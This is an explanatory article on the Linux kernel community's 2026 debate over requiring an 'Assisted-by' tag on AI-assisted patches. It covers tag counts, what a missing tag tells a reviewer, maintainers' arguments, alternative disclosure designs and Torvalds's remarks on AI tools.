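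*Linux Kernel 7.4 RC4 Released* (sk, 2026) reported on 24 November that Torvalds had reached the fourth release candidate. At the usual pace, 7.4 was unlikely to come out before mid-December. In early December 2026, therefore, every finished mainline release from 7.0 to 7.3 still contained the instruction to use the tag. Brauner's short form came too late for the 7.2 merge window in June, so it was probably only in 7.3.

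The wait makes little difference in practice. Contributors write patches for the next kernel, and the maintainers who would have had to enforce the rule had already agreed to drop it. But anyone who looks up the rules in a released kernel's source may find a requirement that no longer applies.

### Can people now submit AI-written code without declaring it?

On 17 October the widely read technology site Slashdot published *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). The story repeated a report by XDA Developers, another news site, that "people no longer have to declare their LLM usage".

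The headline misidentifies the people involved. The rule applied to everyone who sent patches, and the maintainers agreed to drop it. The word "now" was probably premature too, because the patch was still a proposal the day before.

Whether contributors may submit AI-written code without declaring it is harder to judge. The deleted passage in *Submitting patches* contained the strongest demand for disclosure from human contributors and the only warning about what might happen if they ignored it. The remaining text in generated-content.rst requests disclosure, and a contributor who used Claude to write a function and doesn't say so is plainly ignoring that request. Nothing in the surviving text makes silence by itself a ground for rejection, but maintainers can still reject the patch, because generated-content.rst lets them treat tool-generated patches however they like.

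The headline is right that no firm, kernel-wide requirement to declare AI use remains, but readers could wrongly take it to mean that the kernel project no longer asks for disclosure. Antipov covered this point more carefully, telling contributors to name their tools in the cover letter, identify the work those tools did and explain how they checked it.

The developers in Prague agreed that information about AI use didn't need to be in the changelog, but generated-content.rst mentions changelogs as well as cover letters. Linuxiac reported that Levin's patch would leave this document unchanged. Contributors who follow it will therefore still leave a note in git, not only in the mailing list's archive as the summit suggested. Somebody will probably have to send another patch to resolve the difference.

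Suppose Holm lets Claude write her whole driver change for Linux 7.5 and doesn't mention it anywhere. She still has to review the code and sign it. If Paul Renner, her maintainer, asks how she wrote it, she has to answer him, and if she can't explain what the code does, he can reject both patches without reading further. If he doesn't ask, and she can defend every line, the code can go into Linux without anyone else knowing that Claude wrote it. She could have done the same in September by leaving off the tag.

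## How often was the tag used, and what did its absence tell a reviewer?

LWN found the Assisted-by tag on 1,884 of 18,533 commits in the Linux 7.3 cycle, or about 10 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 16,649 also had help from an LLM. If Ida Holm, the fictional developer, had left the tag off her driver patch, her maintainer, Paul Renner, could not have learned much from its absence without at least a rough idea of how many untagged commits did.

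### Four counts in six months

Anyone with a copy of the kernel's git history can count the tagged commits by searching for lines that begin with "Assisted-by:".

In April 2026, LWN found only 31 tagged commits in Linux 7.0. It was too early to judge the rule by that number, because few contributors could have read the document that introduced the tag. The 7.0 merge window closed on 22 February, less than two weeks after Corbet asked Torvalds to pull it. But LWN also found the tag on only 105 of the well over 12,000 commits waiting in linux-next for 7.1. LWN wrote that it had been clear for a while that many contributors were leaving the tag off when they should have added it.

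Corbet reported on 1 July that 7.2-rc1 had 706 tagged commits, "about 5% of the total". He was writing in the thread about Brauner's plan to shorten the tag, and he asked how much people thought LLMs were actually being used. His figure covers only the merge window.

The question came up again on 7 September, just after Torvalds released an unusually large 7.3-rc2. The tag could have shown how much of that release was AI-assisted, but Constantin (2026) noted in *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* that nobody had published a number. LWN's October count, which Linux Stans reported, covered the 7.3 cycle from its start to the seventh release candidate. Only 232 more commits went in before the final release, too few to change the share much.

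| Commits searched | Tagged | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0, whole release | 31 | More than 11,588 | Under 0.3% |
| linux-next in April, waiting for 7.1 | 105 | Well over 12,000 | Under 0.9% |
| Linux 7.2-rc1 | 706 | About 14,000 | About 5% |
| Linux 7.3, through the seventh release candidate | 1,884 | 18,533 | About 10% |

The share roughly doubled between the last two counts, though the figure for 7.3 also includes six weeks of fixes. The counts don't show whether developers were using AI more or whether more of them were following the tagging rule. Each count is best read as a minimum for AI use, and LWN thought the real share was surely much higher.

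### Why 90 percent of contributors is not 90 percent of patches

At the Prague summit, Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics subsystem, guessed that roughly 90 percent of contributors now use LLMs. That guess doesn't show what share of AI-assisted patches went unlabelled, because it counts people, while the 10 percent figure for the tag counts commits.

Airlie's guess that 90 percent of developers use LLMs is consistent with AI help in anywhere from 14 to 98 percent of the commits in 7.3. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that the release had 18,765 commits, not counting merges, from 3,021 developers, 807 of them first-time contributors. Ninety percent of those developers is about 2,719 people. If each of them used an LLM for exactly one patch, 14 percent of the commits had AI help. If they used an LLM for every patch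 and the other 302 developers sent only one patch each, the share was 98 percent.

Contributors certainly differ in how many patches they write. In the list of changes that Torvalds (2026) published with *Linux 7.4-rc2*, Alexei Starovoitov has 40 commits and many others have one. A few developers as prolific as Starovoitov can considerably change the share of patches that are AI-assisted while barely changing the share of contributors who use AI.

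"Use" is also vague. Dave Hansen would count as an LLM user because he searches processor manuals with one, but his patches might not contain any generated lines. If Airlie was including people like him, even the 14 percent minimum is too high.

An estimate by Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, is more useful here because it is about patches. His subsystem had merged 632 patches into its stream of fixes and 648 into its stream for the next release. He thought a third to a half of the 648, or 216 to 324 patches, "seem like AI-driven low-priority fixes, cleanups and clarifications".

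Kicinski judged the patches by appearance, and only in one subsystem. His category leaves out new features written with AI, and it may include fixes that a person wrote by hand after an AI tool found the problem. He gave no estimate for the other 632 patches. Still, he handles these patches every day, and his estimate is well above 10 percent.

### What a reviewer could infer from a missing tag

Suppose that a share *p* of all patches had AI help and a share *t* carried the tag, and that nobody tagged a patch written without AI. The AI-assisted patches without a tag are then *p − t* of the total, and all the patches without a tag are *1 − t*. So the probability that an untagged patch had AI help is:

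(*p* − *t*) / (1 − *t*)

If 100 of 1,000 patches carry the tag, as in 7.3, and AI helped write 500 of the 1,000, including all the tagged ones, then it helped write 400 of the 900 untagged patches. When Renner picks up an untagged patch, there is a 44 percent chance that an AI helped write it.

| Share of all patches with AI help (*p*) | AI-assisted but untagged, per 1,000 patches | Chance that an untagged patch had AI help | Share of AI-assisted patches that carried the tag |
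|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 30% | 200 | 22% | 33% |
| 50% | 400 | 44% | 20% |
| 90% | 800 | 89% | 11% |

The first row shows the rule's goal, in which everybody who used AI added the tag and a patch without one was human work. No kernel developer seems to have believed this was the case in 2026.

In the other rows, Renner learns very little by checking for the tag. If he thought half of all patches had AI help, the tag's absence lowers his estimate for this patch from 50 to 44 percent. If he thought 90 percent did, his estimate falls to 89 percent. With a tenth of patches tagged, the drop cannot exceed ten percentage points, whatever the true value of *p*.

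The problem is low compliance, not the tag's design. If half of all patches had AI help and nine in ten of those carried the tag, the chance that an untagged patch had AI help would fall to about 9 percent, and Renner could reasonably treat it as human work. Enforcement would have had to raise compliance to roughly that level.

Kicinski's range of a third to a half is probably closest to the truth. It gives a 26 to 44 percent chance that an untagged patch was AI-assisted, if his 648 patches were typical of the kernel and a tenth of them were tagged, which are both big assumptions. The 89 percent figure depends on reading Airlie's guess as a share of patches, and there is no good reason to read it that way.

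The assumption about false tags matters less. Some careful contributors probably tagged patches where the model had only corrected their English, which the advisory board's guidelines don't count as help. If that was true of one tagged patch in ten, the 44 percent figure rises to 46 percent.

The formula gives an average for the whole kernel, but a maintainer usually knows something about the sender. Brauner complained on 1 July that, apart from core contributors, most people didn't care and would not disclose their use of AI. If he was right, a missing tag was decent evidence of human work when the developer normally used it, but almost no evidence when the patch came from a stranger, and strangers were the people a reviewer most needed to know about. A missing tag was also useless as evidence for commits from the maintainer who removed it before applying patches.

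When present, the tag at least showed that a contributor had used AI, though not how much. Renner couldn't have told from the tag or its absence whether the code was any good.

### How much the kernel grew

Fewer than one commit in nine carried the tag, and the total number of commits was rising quickly. Phoronix, a Linux news site, counted 12,468 commits in the merge window for Linux 7.0, 16,267 for 7.3 and 19,671 for 7.4, according to figures reprinted by Slashdot.

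Phoronix's figures aren't comparable with LWN's 18,533, although the numbers look similar. Phoronix includes merge commits, which git creates to record the joining of two histories, for instance when Torvalds pulls Renner's tree into his own. These don't normally correspond to a patch somebody wrote. LWN leaves them out, but its count covers a merge window and the weeks of fixes after it, while Phoronix stops at the end of the window.

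The non-merge figures below for 7.0 and 7.1 come from LWN's *The second half of the 7.0 merge window* and *The rest of the 7.1 merge window*. Those for 7.3 and 7.4 come from sk's *Linux Kernel 7.4 RC1 is Officially Released* (2026).

| Merge window | All commits (Phoronix) | Without merges |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 7.0 | 12,468 | 11,588 |
| Linux 7.1 | 13,963 | 12,996 |
| Linux 7.2 | 14,395 | No figure |
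| Linux 7.3 | 16,267 | 15,267 |
| Linux 7.4 | 19,671 | 18,591 |

Phoronix took its 7.4 figure on the morning of 1 November, a few hours before -rc1, and the final total was 19,780. By either count, the 7.4 window was a little over a fifth larger than the previous one. Excluding merge commits, it brought in more commits in two weeks than 7.3 had by its seventh release candidate.

The 58 percent rise since 7.0 slightly exaggerates the trend, because 7.0 had a small window. The seven windows from 6.15 to 7.1 averaged about 13,200 commits, and 7.4 had about 50 percent more than that. Linux 6.7, whose window was in late 2023, had 15,418 non-merge commits, slightly more than 7.3. The sustained growth is new, with each window since 7.0 larger than the last.

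### Why it grew

Torvalds explained the size of 7.4-rc1 when he released it on 1 November. He thought the reason was "the by now obvious one", meaning AI, and he took the size as a good sign. Wallen's *Linux 7.4 is "Much Healthier" Thanks to AI* quotes him as being "*much* happier with the flood of AI-triggered work going into the merge window". Previously, such work had shown up mainly as extra fixes during the release candidates.

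"AI-triggered" is broader than "AI-written". *Linux 7.4's Merge Window is Huge* (Rudra, 2026) reports that the flood included bug fixes and a growing number of patches that AI tools had suggested, though developers often rewrote the suggestions. For example, an AI tool might find a missing error check in Holm's driver, and Holm might write the fix herself. Her commit would be part of the flood, but she could reasonably think it didn't need the tag.

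The tag counts can't confirm Torvalds's explanation. The 7.3 window had 3,679 more non-merge commits than the 7.0 window. Even if all 1,884 tagged commits in 7.3 existed only because of AI, they could account for only about half of that increase, and some of them arrived after the window closed. The rest of the increase could be unlabelled AI work, human fixes for bugs that AI found, or ordinary growth. A count for 7.4 will be even harder to interpret, because the maintainers agreed, ten days before its merge window opened, to drop the tag.

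Torvalds thought a second reason might explain a small part of the increase in 7.4's size. Developers expected it to be the next long-term support (LTS) release, which gets fixes for at least two years, so they had an incentive to finish features in time.

Greg Kroah-Hartman replied in early November that people should count on 7.3 as the LTS release instead. If developers were forcing features into 7.4 to make it an LTS release, he wrote, "that is the best possible reason NOT to make it an LTS" (Sneddon, 2026, *Linux 7.3 is likely to be the next LTS kernel*). His reply doesn't rule out Torvalds's second reason, because it came after the merge window had closed, and a mistaken expectation could have brought in just as many patches as a correct one. But that reason can't explain why 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3 had also grown.

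Automated changes explain very little of the rise in commits. About a third of the lines in the 7.4-rc1 patch were register definitions for AMD graphics chips, and the same was true of 7.3-rc1. Vaughan-Nichols lists these definitions as one of two reasons for the record size of 7.3. They do explain the number of lines, but a single commit can add thousands of lines.

Coccinelle also made clean-ups across thousands of files, mostly one or two lines each. Torvalds received them for the 7.4 merge window but left them for -rc2 because he was travelling. They made that release candidate look enormous, but they are not included in the 19,671.

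Small clean-ups made by hand, or apparently by hand, are harder to rule out. During the 7.0 window, different people sent 89 tiny changes to one unfinished Wi-Fi driver, which surprised Kroah-Hartman. LWN's summary doesn't attribute them to AI. Kicinski later suspected that patches like these were AI-driven, but beginners have traditionally sent them too.

AI is probably the main cause of the growth since 7.2. Torvalds and Kicinski both see the patches arrive, and neither of the other explanations accounts for growth over several releases in a row. AI's share of the growth is still a guess. Torvalds joked on 6 September that everyone would blame AI for the size of 7.3-rc2, "whether that's really the cause or not", when he couldn't find a reason for it.

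### "We can just take it for granted"

By 8 November Torvalds was no longer joking when he wrote that AI fixes had driven much of 7.4-rc2. He said he would probably stop repeating it because "we can just take it for granted". Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) noted that he didn't identify the patches or the tools.

Starovoitov maintains BPF, a part of the kernel that checks that small programs are safe and then runs them inside the kernel. According to the same message, he had told Torvalds that BPF fixes were now coming in faster than new bug reports, which would mean that the backlog there is shrinking. Torvalds called this "lovely if true" and thought that most other areas hadn't reached that point yet.

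The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* changed this to BPF seeing "more AI-written fixes than bug reports". According to Torvalds, Starovoitov had compared new reports with all fixes, regardless of who or what wrote them.

Torvalds had hoped that more AI work in the merge window would mean less of it afterwards, but there was little sign of that by the end of November. He called the fourth release candidate huge, with small fixes all over the kernel (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4*). A week later, the fifth was also full of fixes (González, 2026, *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones*). Maintainers have to read all of this. Kicinski described his team as "completely overwhelmed" and said they were already using several AI models to help with reviewing.

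## What were the arguments for keeping and for dropping the tag?

The July debate about the tag started because Jori Koolstra, a fairly new contributor, read the documentation on AI assistants and followed its rule by adding the model's name to some clean-up commits. On 2 July Koolstra admitted to having "triggered this whole discussion". The debate ran through two mailing-list threads, Christian Brauner's about shortening the tag and Jeff Layton's about deleting it, and resumed in October.

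The arguments often mixed two questions: whether contributors should tell reviewers that they had used AI, and whether git should keep a permanent record of it. Quite a few people wanted the disclosure without the record. In Brauner's thread on 2 July, for example, Laurent Pinchart wrote that he didn't see "a lot of value" in the tag and wanted the information somewhere git would discard it.

### What a reviewer could do with the information

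Greg Kroah-Hartman wanted to keep the tag because it helped him decide how to review a patch. On 2 July he said it was already useful for many patches in his subsystems, and the next day he wrote in Layton's thread that he had no interest in statistics but did care about "how do I review this patch". Pinchart used the information in the same way, and also to decide how soon to look at a patch. He needed it in some readable form when the patch arrived, but not necessarily as a tag.

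Layton asked what they meant to do with it. Would a tagged patch get extra review, or would they ignore it? Kroah-Hartman answered only that such a patch needed a different kind of evaluation. Suppose Ida Holm, the fictional developer, wrote her sensor driver by hand. Paul Renner can probably assume that she looked up the humidity register's address in the chip's manual. If an LLM wrote the driver, he might check the address himself.

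Other developers thought the author mattered much more than the tool. Krzysztof Kozlowski wrote on 2 July that he trusted a person, or didn't, regardless of what they had used. Mauro Carvalho Chehab said on 6 July that he only wanted a proper patch that passed his review. Mark Brown remembered the tag's purpose much as Kroah-Hartman described it, but suspected that the differences reviewers were seeing came from the skill of the person using the tool. David Hildenbrand wrote that when somebody tells an LLM exactly what to write and gets the code they would have typed anyway, the tag is about as helpful as "Assisted-by: vim", which would credit a text editor.

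These replies are convincing when the maintainer already knows the developer, but they don't help with strangers. If Brauner was right, strangers were also the least likely to add the tag.

Lorenzo Stoakes thought the tag would also make it easier to raise AI use with contributors. A maintainer who suspects AI use and says so risks an angry denial, but if the contributor has already admitted it, the two can simply talk about it. Stoakes had once relied on his own judgment instead, telling a submitter they would have to rebuild trust because of what he considered overwhelming evidence of AI slop (careless machine-generated work). Other developers disagreed, which led to "a very long and draining discussion" that he didn't want to repeat.

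Kozlowski replied that people who send slop like that will never use the tag, so it would not have prevented the dispute. Stoakes answered that he already found the tag useful in his own reviews, and that "Some information > no information." I think both were right, since the tag made conversations easier with people who were willing to have them.

### Tracing bugs to a model

Jonathan Corbet recalled on 1 July that one purpose of the tag was to let developers find the commits an LLM had helped with if it turned out to be prone to particular security problems, which required a permanent record. He also mentioned copyright rulings. He wouldn't guess whether the record would ever prove useful.

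If researchers discovered that one model tends to free the same memory twice when handling errors, a script could use the original form of the tag to list every commit that named the model. Maintainers could then recheck the error handling in each. The list would be very incomplete, because only about one commit in ten carried any tag. But that is less of a problem here than for a reviewer guessing about an untagged patch, because maintainers could still fix the faulty commits on the list.

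The developers gave up the ability to use the tag to find one model's mistakes almost without noticing. On 3 July Pinchart wrote that, unless he had missed something, nobody in the thread wanted to keep the agent name and model. The short tag left both out. After the Prague summit, LPAR complained that nobody would be able to tell readily whether LLM-generated code had introduced a defect. For defects specific to one model, the July change had already removed most of that ability.

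Stoakes also hoped the tag would provide some data on how often patches caused bugs with and without LLMs. In principle these bugs are easy to count, because later repairs often carry a Fixes tag. But the comparison would be misleading if many untagged patches also had AI help. In the earlier example, 500 of 1,000 patches had AI help but only 100 were tagged. If 2 percent of AI-assisted patches caused a bug and 1 percent of the others did, the bug rate would be 2 percent for tagged patches and 1.4 percent for untagged ones, because 400 of the 900 untagged patches also had AI help. AI would seem to raise the bug rate by less than 40 percent when it had actually doubled it.

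That assumes that people who add the tag are as careful as people who don't. If they are more careful, which seems likely, the remaining difference could disappear. Pinchart conceded that a searchable tag in git could help "slightly" with tracing and counting bugs, but thought a plain remark at submission would serve Stoakes's other purposes just as well.

Kernel developers already had a better way to record their use of older tools. Christoph Hellwig, another kernel developer, pointed out on 2 July that people who use Coccinelle often put the script in the commit message. Readers can study or rerun the script, which wouldn't fit in a tag. The nearest equivalent for an LLM is the prompt, though the same prompt may produce different code the next time. Developers rarely used the tag for older tools anyway. Stoakes searched the git history on 7 July for Assisted-by lines that mentioned Coccinelle,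 sparse, smatch or clang, and found 30.

### A rule that many people ignored

Layton's first reason for deleting the requirement was that not everybody followed it. Stoakes replied that this was true of every rule in the kernel, and asked whether Layton wanted to drop them all. He told Layton to argue instead that most people ignored the rule and that it had too little value left. By October, Levin was making roughly that argument, with figures.

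Pinchart thought a rule could still do some good even when people broke it. On 2 July he wrote that kernel development relies largely on trust, and that contributors who know they should disclose their AI use but hide it can expect maintainers to demand more of them or reject their patches outright. He hoped that the vast majority of people who knew about the rule would obey it, and said others could call him naive for this. He made much the same argument in October, according to Linuxiac.

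His argument depends on people knowing the rule, and, as Levin noted, some didn't. The wording was also weak enough to excuse people who left the tag off deliberately. Hildenbrand observed on 3 July that the documentation said only "should", which he read as "rather nice to have". He added that some subsystems seemed to encourage people not to use the tag. Contributors who left it off there were hardly being deceitful.

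### Free advertising

Brauner's complaint about advertising was the easiest to deal with. Even Stoakes, who wanted to keep the tag, agreed that the model name should go.

Kroah-Hartman didn't mind what name people used and told Layton they could make one up. On 3 July he added that some contributors might want to show off their model, while some companies refused to let their developers name one. Theodore Ts'o pointed out that a developer might be testing a product whose name wasn't public yet. But he also thought that the tool around the model was starting to matter, because the same model can run inside different coding agents. That is a reason to record more detail, not less as Brauner proposed.

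At least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches, perhaps for the same reason. Corbet gave no reason in his message of 22 July, but he asked whether the shorter tag would end the practice, so he may have suspected that the product names were the problem.

Removing the tag at that stage doesn't affect the review, because the reviewers have already seen it in the email. But it prevents anyone from tracing bugs to AI-assisted patches using git alone. It also makes contributors who followed the rule indistinguishable, in the permanent record, from those who didn't.

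### What honest contributors had to lose

Vlastimil Babka argued that the rule "penalizes those who disclose so obviously they won't". Adding the tag invites suspicion, and a contributor who leaves it off can deny using AI, which the maintainer usually can't disprove.

Kozlowski confirmed that the penalty was real, at least in his own case. Seeing the tag on a reasonable patch set his "spider-senses tingling" and caused what he called unnecessary prejudice. Pinchart wasn't sure the prejudice was unnecessary. He referred to unnamed studies suggesting that generative AI use leads to cognitive decline, and said he had heard experienced developers admit to doing whatever a reviewer asked without really trying to understand it. He thought reviewers were right to be wary if such developers started using LLMs.

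Koolstra tries to review small fixes from first-time contributors but doesn't bother "if it reeks of AI", and said the kernel's mentorship programme had the same policy. These reviews are meant to interest people in kernel work, and Koolstra saw no point in that if an LLM had done the work. This is a sensible way to spend volunteer time, but it gives beginners who used an LLM a good reason not to disclose it, since they could lose the review.

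The tag's main benefit was hard to separate from this penalty. Kroah-Hartman wanted the tag so that he could treat some patches differently, and Pinchart gave them a different priority. For contributors, different treatment usually means more questions or a longer wait. Reviewers could have removed the penalty by treating tagged patches like any others, but then they would have had little use for the tag.

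Pinchart joked in reply that people who promote LLMs claim such large gains in productivity that a small penalty during review can't be that bad. The argument has some force, but it depends on the penalty being small. Holm might save a day by generating her driver and lose an hour to extra questions, but if Renner puts the patch at the bottom of his queue and she misses the merge window, she loses more than two months.

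By October the penalty seems to have discouraged some contributors from disclosing their use of LLMs. Linux Stans reported that some knew the rule but stayed quiet, partly because they feared a backlash against LLM users. At the summit, Linus Torvalds said he thought shame kept many people from admitting that they used LLMs. He also feared that some would give up on LLMs entirely if the project insisted on a tag.

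The evidence that the tag caused shame is much better than the evidence that it scared people away. If Dave Airlie was even roughly right that 90 percent of contributors used LLMs, the tag can't have put many people off. They seem to have kept using the tools and left out the tag. Torvalds may have been thinking of a stricter rule than the one that existed, and a rule with real penalties could well have had the effect he feared.

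### Five alternatives, tried on three patches

Several developers suggested something between the full tag and no disclosure. To compare their designs, suppose Holm sends Renner three patches. She wrote the first by hand and had an LLM translate the commit message into English. She also wrote the code in the second by hand, but an LLM generated the tests. For the third, she typed one sentence and the LLM generated the entire change.

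| Design | Translated message | Generated tests | Wholly generated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short tag | "Assisted-by: LLM", or nothing, depending on how Holm reads the rule | "Assisted-by: LLM" | "Assisted-by: LLM" |
| Tag with a note | "Assisted-by: LLM # translate patch description" | "Assisted-by: LLM # generate some test cases" | "Assisted-by: LLM # generate most of the code" |
| Rules set by each subsystem | Whatever Renner's subsystem asks for | Whatever Renner's subsystem asks for | Whatever Renner's subsystem asks for |
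| Cover letter, or a remark below the three hyphens | A sentence about the translation | A sentence about the tests | An account of the request and of what Holm checked |
| "Not-assisted-by" | Unclear | No tag | No tag |

The short tag has the same main fault as the original, because Renner sees the same line on the second patch as on the third. Boris Burkov, another kernel developer, asked on 2 July how much AI help should count and listed seven levels, from generating a patch with a single prompt to learning something from the AI summary above a page of Google results.

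Burkov always used the tag when an LLM had written the patch, even if he had then reviewed every line. He didn't use it when he had only explored designs, found a bug or reviewed his own patch with an LLM, because if those uses counted, nearly every patch would need the tag and the distinction would become meaningless. Stoakes made the same distinction. Neither settled whether the translated message needed the tag. Burkov's list was about code, and he noted only that English text raised similar questions.

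Hildenbrand's note solves most of this. He proposed it on 1 July because he mainly wanted to know how people had used an LLM. He thought some document already asked for that but couldn't find it; he was probably thinking of generated-content.rst. His draft of 7 July required a tag when AI had generated "significant portions of code, comments, or patch descriptions". Under that wording, all three of Holm's patches need a tag, and Renner can tell them apart at a glance.

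Pinchart, Stoakes and Koolstra all liked the idea. Konstantin Ryabitsev found that he could teach an agent to add similar labels by itself. This would help contributors who forget, but the agent can't know how much of its work the human later rewrites. Renner also still has to take Holm's word for it, and nobody will use the last of Hildenbrand's half-joking labels on the patches that deserve it, which are the ones reviewers most want to identify.

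Brauner didn't see who would enforce such notes across the whole kernel, and he didn't want the extra bureaucracy in his own subsystems. He suggested that the memory-management developers, who included some of the tag's keenest users, write down what they needed in their own handbook. The people who want the information would then do the work of asking for it, but Holm would have to look up a new rule whenever she sent a patch to a different subsystem. Hildenbrand doubted that more subsystem-specific tags were a good idea. He preferred one very simple rule for the entire kernel or no tag at all, though he thought separate rules for cover letters might be more reasonable.

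Disclosure in the cover letter had the widest support, and the Prague summit eventually suggested it. Layton had argued on 2 July that prose there could convey far more detail than a tag without cluttering the changelogs. Pinchart and Hildenbrand were happy with this approach, and Pinchart pointed to the Kubernetes project, which requires disclosure but forbids Assisted-by lines. Even Stoakes conceded that there might be a stronger case for tags on submissions than for keeping them in git. But he objected to relying on prose, because a reviewer can immediately see a standard tag and search for it, which is harder with "vague paragraphs".

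For Holm's third patch, prose is clearly better than the tag, because she can tell Renner what she asked the AI for, which parts she checked and whether she tried the driver on a real sensor. For the translated message, a short note at the end would do just as well. Replacing the tag with prose is worse for anyone who later works from git alone.

Thomas Gleixner was half-joking when he proposed a Not-assisted-by tag, but it would have changed the incentives. Contributors gain nothing by adding Assisted-by, whereas someone who wrote a patch by hand would be glad to say so, particularly if it made Arnd Bergmann more willing to help. A contributor might also forget to add Assisted-by, but would have to lie to put Not-assisted-by on generated code.

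People would still have a reason to lie, and the lie would be about as hard to disprove as a missing tag is now. It would also be unclear again where to draw the line. Holm might feel entitled to the tag because she wrote every line of her first patch, but an LLM wrote the English that Renner is reading.

### Enforce the rule or drop it

Corbet had posed the same choice on 1 July, before he put it to the summit. He wrote that "a rule that everybody ignores is less than useful" and that he would have raised the matter on the Technical Advisory Board if he had still been a member.

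Babka answered that the tag was impossible to enforce. He said a maintainer can confront someone about a missing tag, but the person can deny everything, and even many signs of LLM use in a patch are not definite proof. He believed this had already happened in memory management, but said he couldn't prove that either. Kroah-Hartman said that if he suspected someone wasn't reporting AI use, he would ask them to, and if they lied, "that's on them".

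Some maintainers thought they could recognise bad AI patches without a tag. Chehab said the descriptions read as if written by "a former literature professor that just took his first job as junior programmer". Other signs were useless comments, randomly renamed variables and unnecessary rewrites. He suggested adapting Sashiko, an automated system that uses LLMs to review kernel patches, to detect such patches and add a warning. He thought this would probably be more reliable than asking people for a tag.

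The signs on Chehab's list are mostly faults that a reviewer would object to in any patch. Reviewers who look for them will catch careless AI work but miss the clean, well-tested driver that Holm generated and then checked. Hildenbrand agreed that nobody could enforce disclosure, but said it was still easy to catch people using AI irresponsibly, and those were the people he cared about. On that view, maintainers can manage without the rule because they can reject bad patches for their faults.

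An automatic detector would have to be extremely accurate before maintainers could use it to enforce disclosure. Of the same 1,000 patches, 900 carry no tag, and 400 of those are AI-assisted while 500 are human-written. If a detector caught 80 percent of the AI-assisted patches and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the human-written ones (both rates are invented), it would flag 320 patches correctly and 25 wrongly, so about one accusation in 14 would be false. In a cycle the size of Linux 7.3, more than 450 patches would be wrongly flagged, and their authors would have to defend work they had done by hand. Stoakes's experience suggests how much trouble even one disputed accusation can cause.

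Corbet's choice leaves out a middle course. Maintainers could have required every patch to state whether an LLM had written part of it, with checkpatch.pl reporting an error if the answer was missing. They can't check whether a Signed-off-by line is truthful either, but nobody forgets it because they can refuse any patch that lacks one. A required answer would have caught the contributors who had never heard of the rule. Those who knew the rule but didn't want to disclose would have had to lie, and Pinchart's argument about trust is much stronger against a lie than against an omission.

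A stricter version of the tag would not have removed the penalty for honest answers, and it would have added a line to more than 18,000 commits per release. Brauner already considered the existing tag noise and would surely have disliked a stricter one. Many developers in Prague thought the tag was no longer needed, so the group was unlikely to make it stricter.

If only honest people follow the disclosure rule, maintainers learn only about honest people's patches. Stoakes argued that this still has some value. It may not last, though, because contributors who disclose and then wait longer for a review have a reason not to disclose next time. Stoakes still preferred a weak rule to none because he could point people to it when they misbehaved, and he expected people to take its removal as "carte blanche to do whatever".

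Babka and Stoakes disagreed about the tag, but both wanted maintainers to be able to give low priority to anything they perceived as LLM slop. Babka wanted them to be able to do this without fearing that others would call them irresponsible, and Koolstra agreed that they shouldn't have to defend such a decision. Stoakes said that he had done this and that the second-guessing had exhausted him, so he wanted "total clarity" that it was allowed. He worried that LLMs can generate patches much faster than maintainers can read them.

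Chehab proposed putting part of this in writing. His draft rule required a human to write every patch, or to review and modify it, and to understand exactly what it did and why. Maintainers would reject purely machine-generated patches unless they were trivial, such as typo fixes. Holm's third patch would fail this rule if she had sent it as the LLM produced it, even if she had read every line and found nothing to change.

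When a contributor denies using AI, maintainers can still use the advisory board's guideline about patches their author can't explain. Renner can't prove that an LLM wrote Holm's driver, but he can ask her why it reads the humidity register twice and see whether she knows.

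## What did Torvalds say about AI bans, and does the argument hold?

Linus Torvalds would probably approve of Renner's question about the humidity register. He thinks maintainers should care whether contributors understand their code, but should let contributors choose their own tools. In 2026 he defended AI tools in three separate mailing list discussions, which press reports often treat as one.

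| Date | What the thread was about | Whom Torvalds answered | His main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 January | The wording of generated-content.rst | Lorenzo Stoakes, who wanted stronger language about AI slop | Documentation can't stop bad AI patches |
| Mid-July | AI review of patches on the linux-media list | Laurent Pinchart, who had raised the ethics of using LLMs | Linux is not an "anti-AI" project, and objectors can fork it |
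| 13 October | Levin's patch to remove the Assisted-by tag | Pinchart, who wanted the project to state what it expected | Rules against using particular tools are "stupid" |

Torvalds's July remark wasn't about the tag, but people often repeat it as his answer to those who wanted to keep the tag in October. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced the remark on 16 July and gave the linux-media list as its source. Slashdot ran it as a story on 17 July, and in October listed that story separately below its report on the tag. The two exchanges are easy to confuse because Torvalds was answering Pinchart both times, and developers were also arguing about the tag in other threads in July.

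### January: documentation and AI slop

In early January Dave Hansen was on the third version of the advisory board's guidelines on tool-generated content. Stoakes told him that maintainers were seeing "a lot more LLM slop than we used to", according to PC Gamer's *There is *zero* point in talking about AI slop*. Stoakes also objected to calling LLMs "just another tool", because he thought this amounted to saying that the kernel was immune to the harm they had done elsewhere.

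Torvalds replied that Stoakes's own position was "the silly one". In his message of 7 January he wrote that there was no point in talking about AI slop, because the people who send it "aren't going to document their patches as such", and that the documentation was "for good actors". He wanted it to call AI "just a tool" because some developers expected AI to be a disaster and others expected it to revolutionise software engineering, and he didn't want the kernel's documentation to side with either.

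PC Gamer took this to mean that he opposed any mention of AI in kernel documentation, which overstates his position. Levin's document for AI assistants had entered Corbet's tree the day before, and Torvalds accepted it for Linux 7.0 the following month.

Torvalds was right that careless senders don't label their patches. But Stoakes had two other reasons for wanting strong language, and neither depended on the senders' honesty. He wanted a document to "refer back to" when he rejected a series, and he feared an influx of AI patches if the tech press announced that the kernel now accepted them.

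A written rule makes patches easier to reject. If Renner turns down a series of 40 generated patches and links to a kernel-wide document, the sender can't easily accuse him of making up the rule. Hansen's final text gave Stoakes much of what he wanted on this point. It also stayed fairly neutral, as Torvalds had asked, by covering older tools as well as LLMs.

Stoakes's worry about the press looks reasonable, because Slashdot's October headline was close to the one he had feared. It is hard to tell whether such headlines brought in more patches. The record merge window for 7.4 opened at about the same time, but contributors must have written most of those patches earlier.

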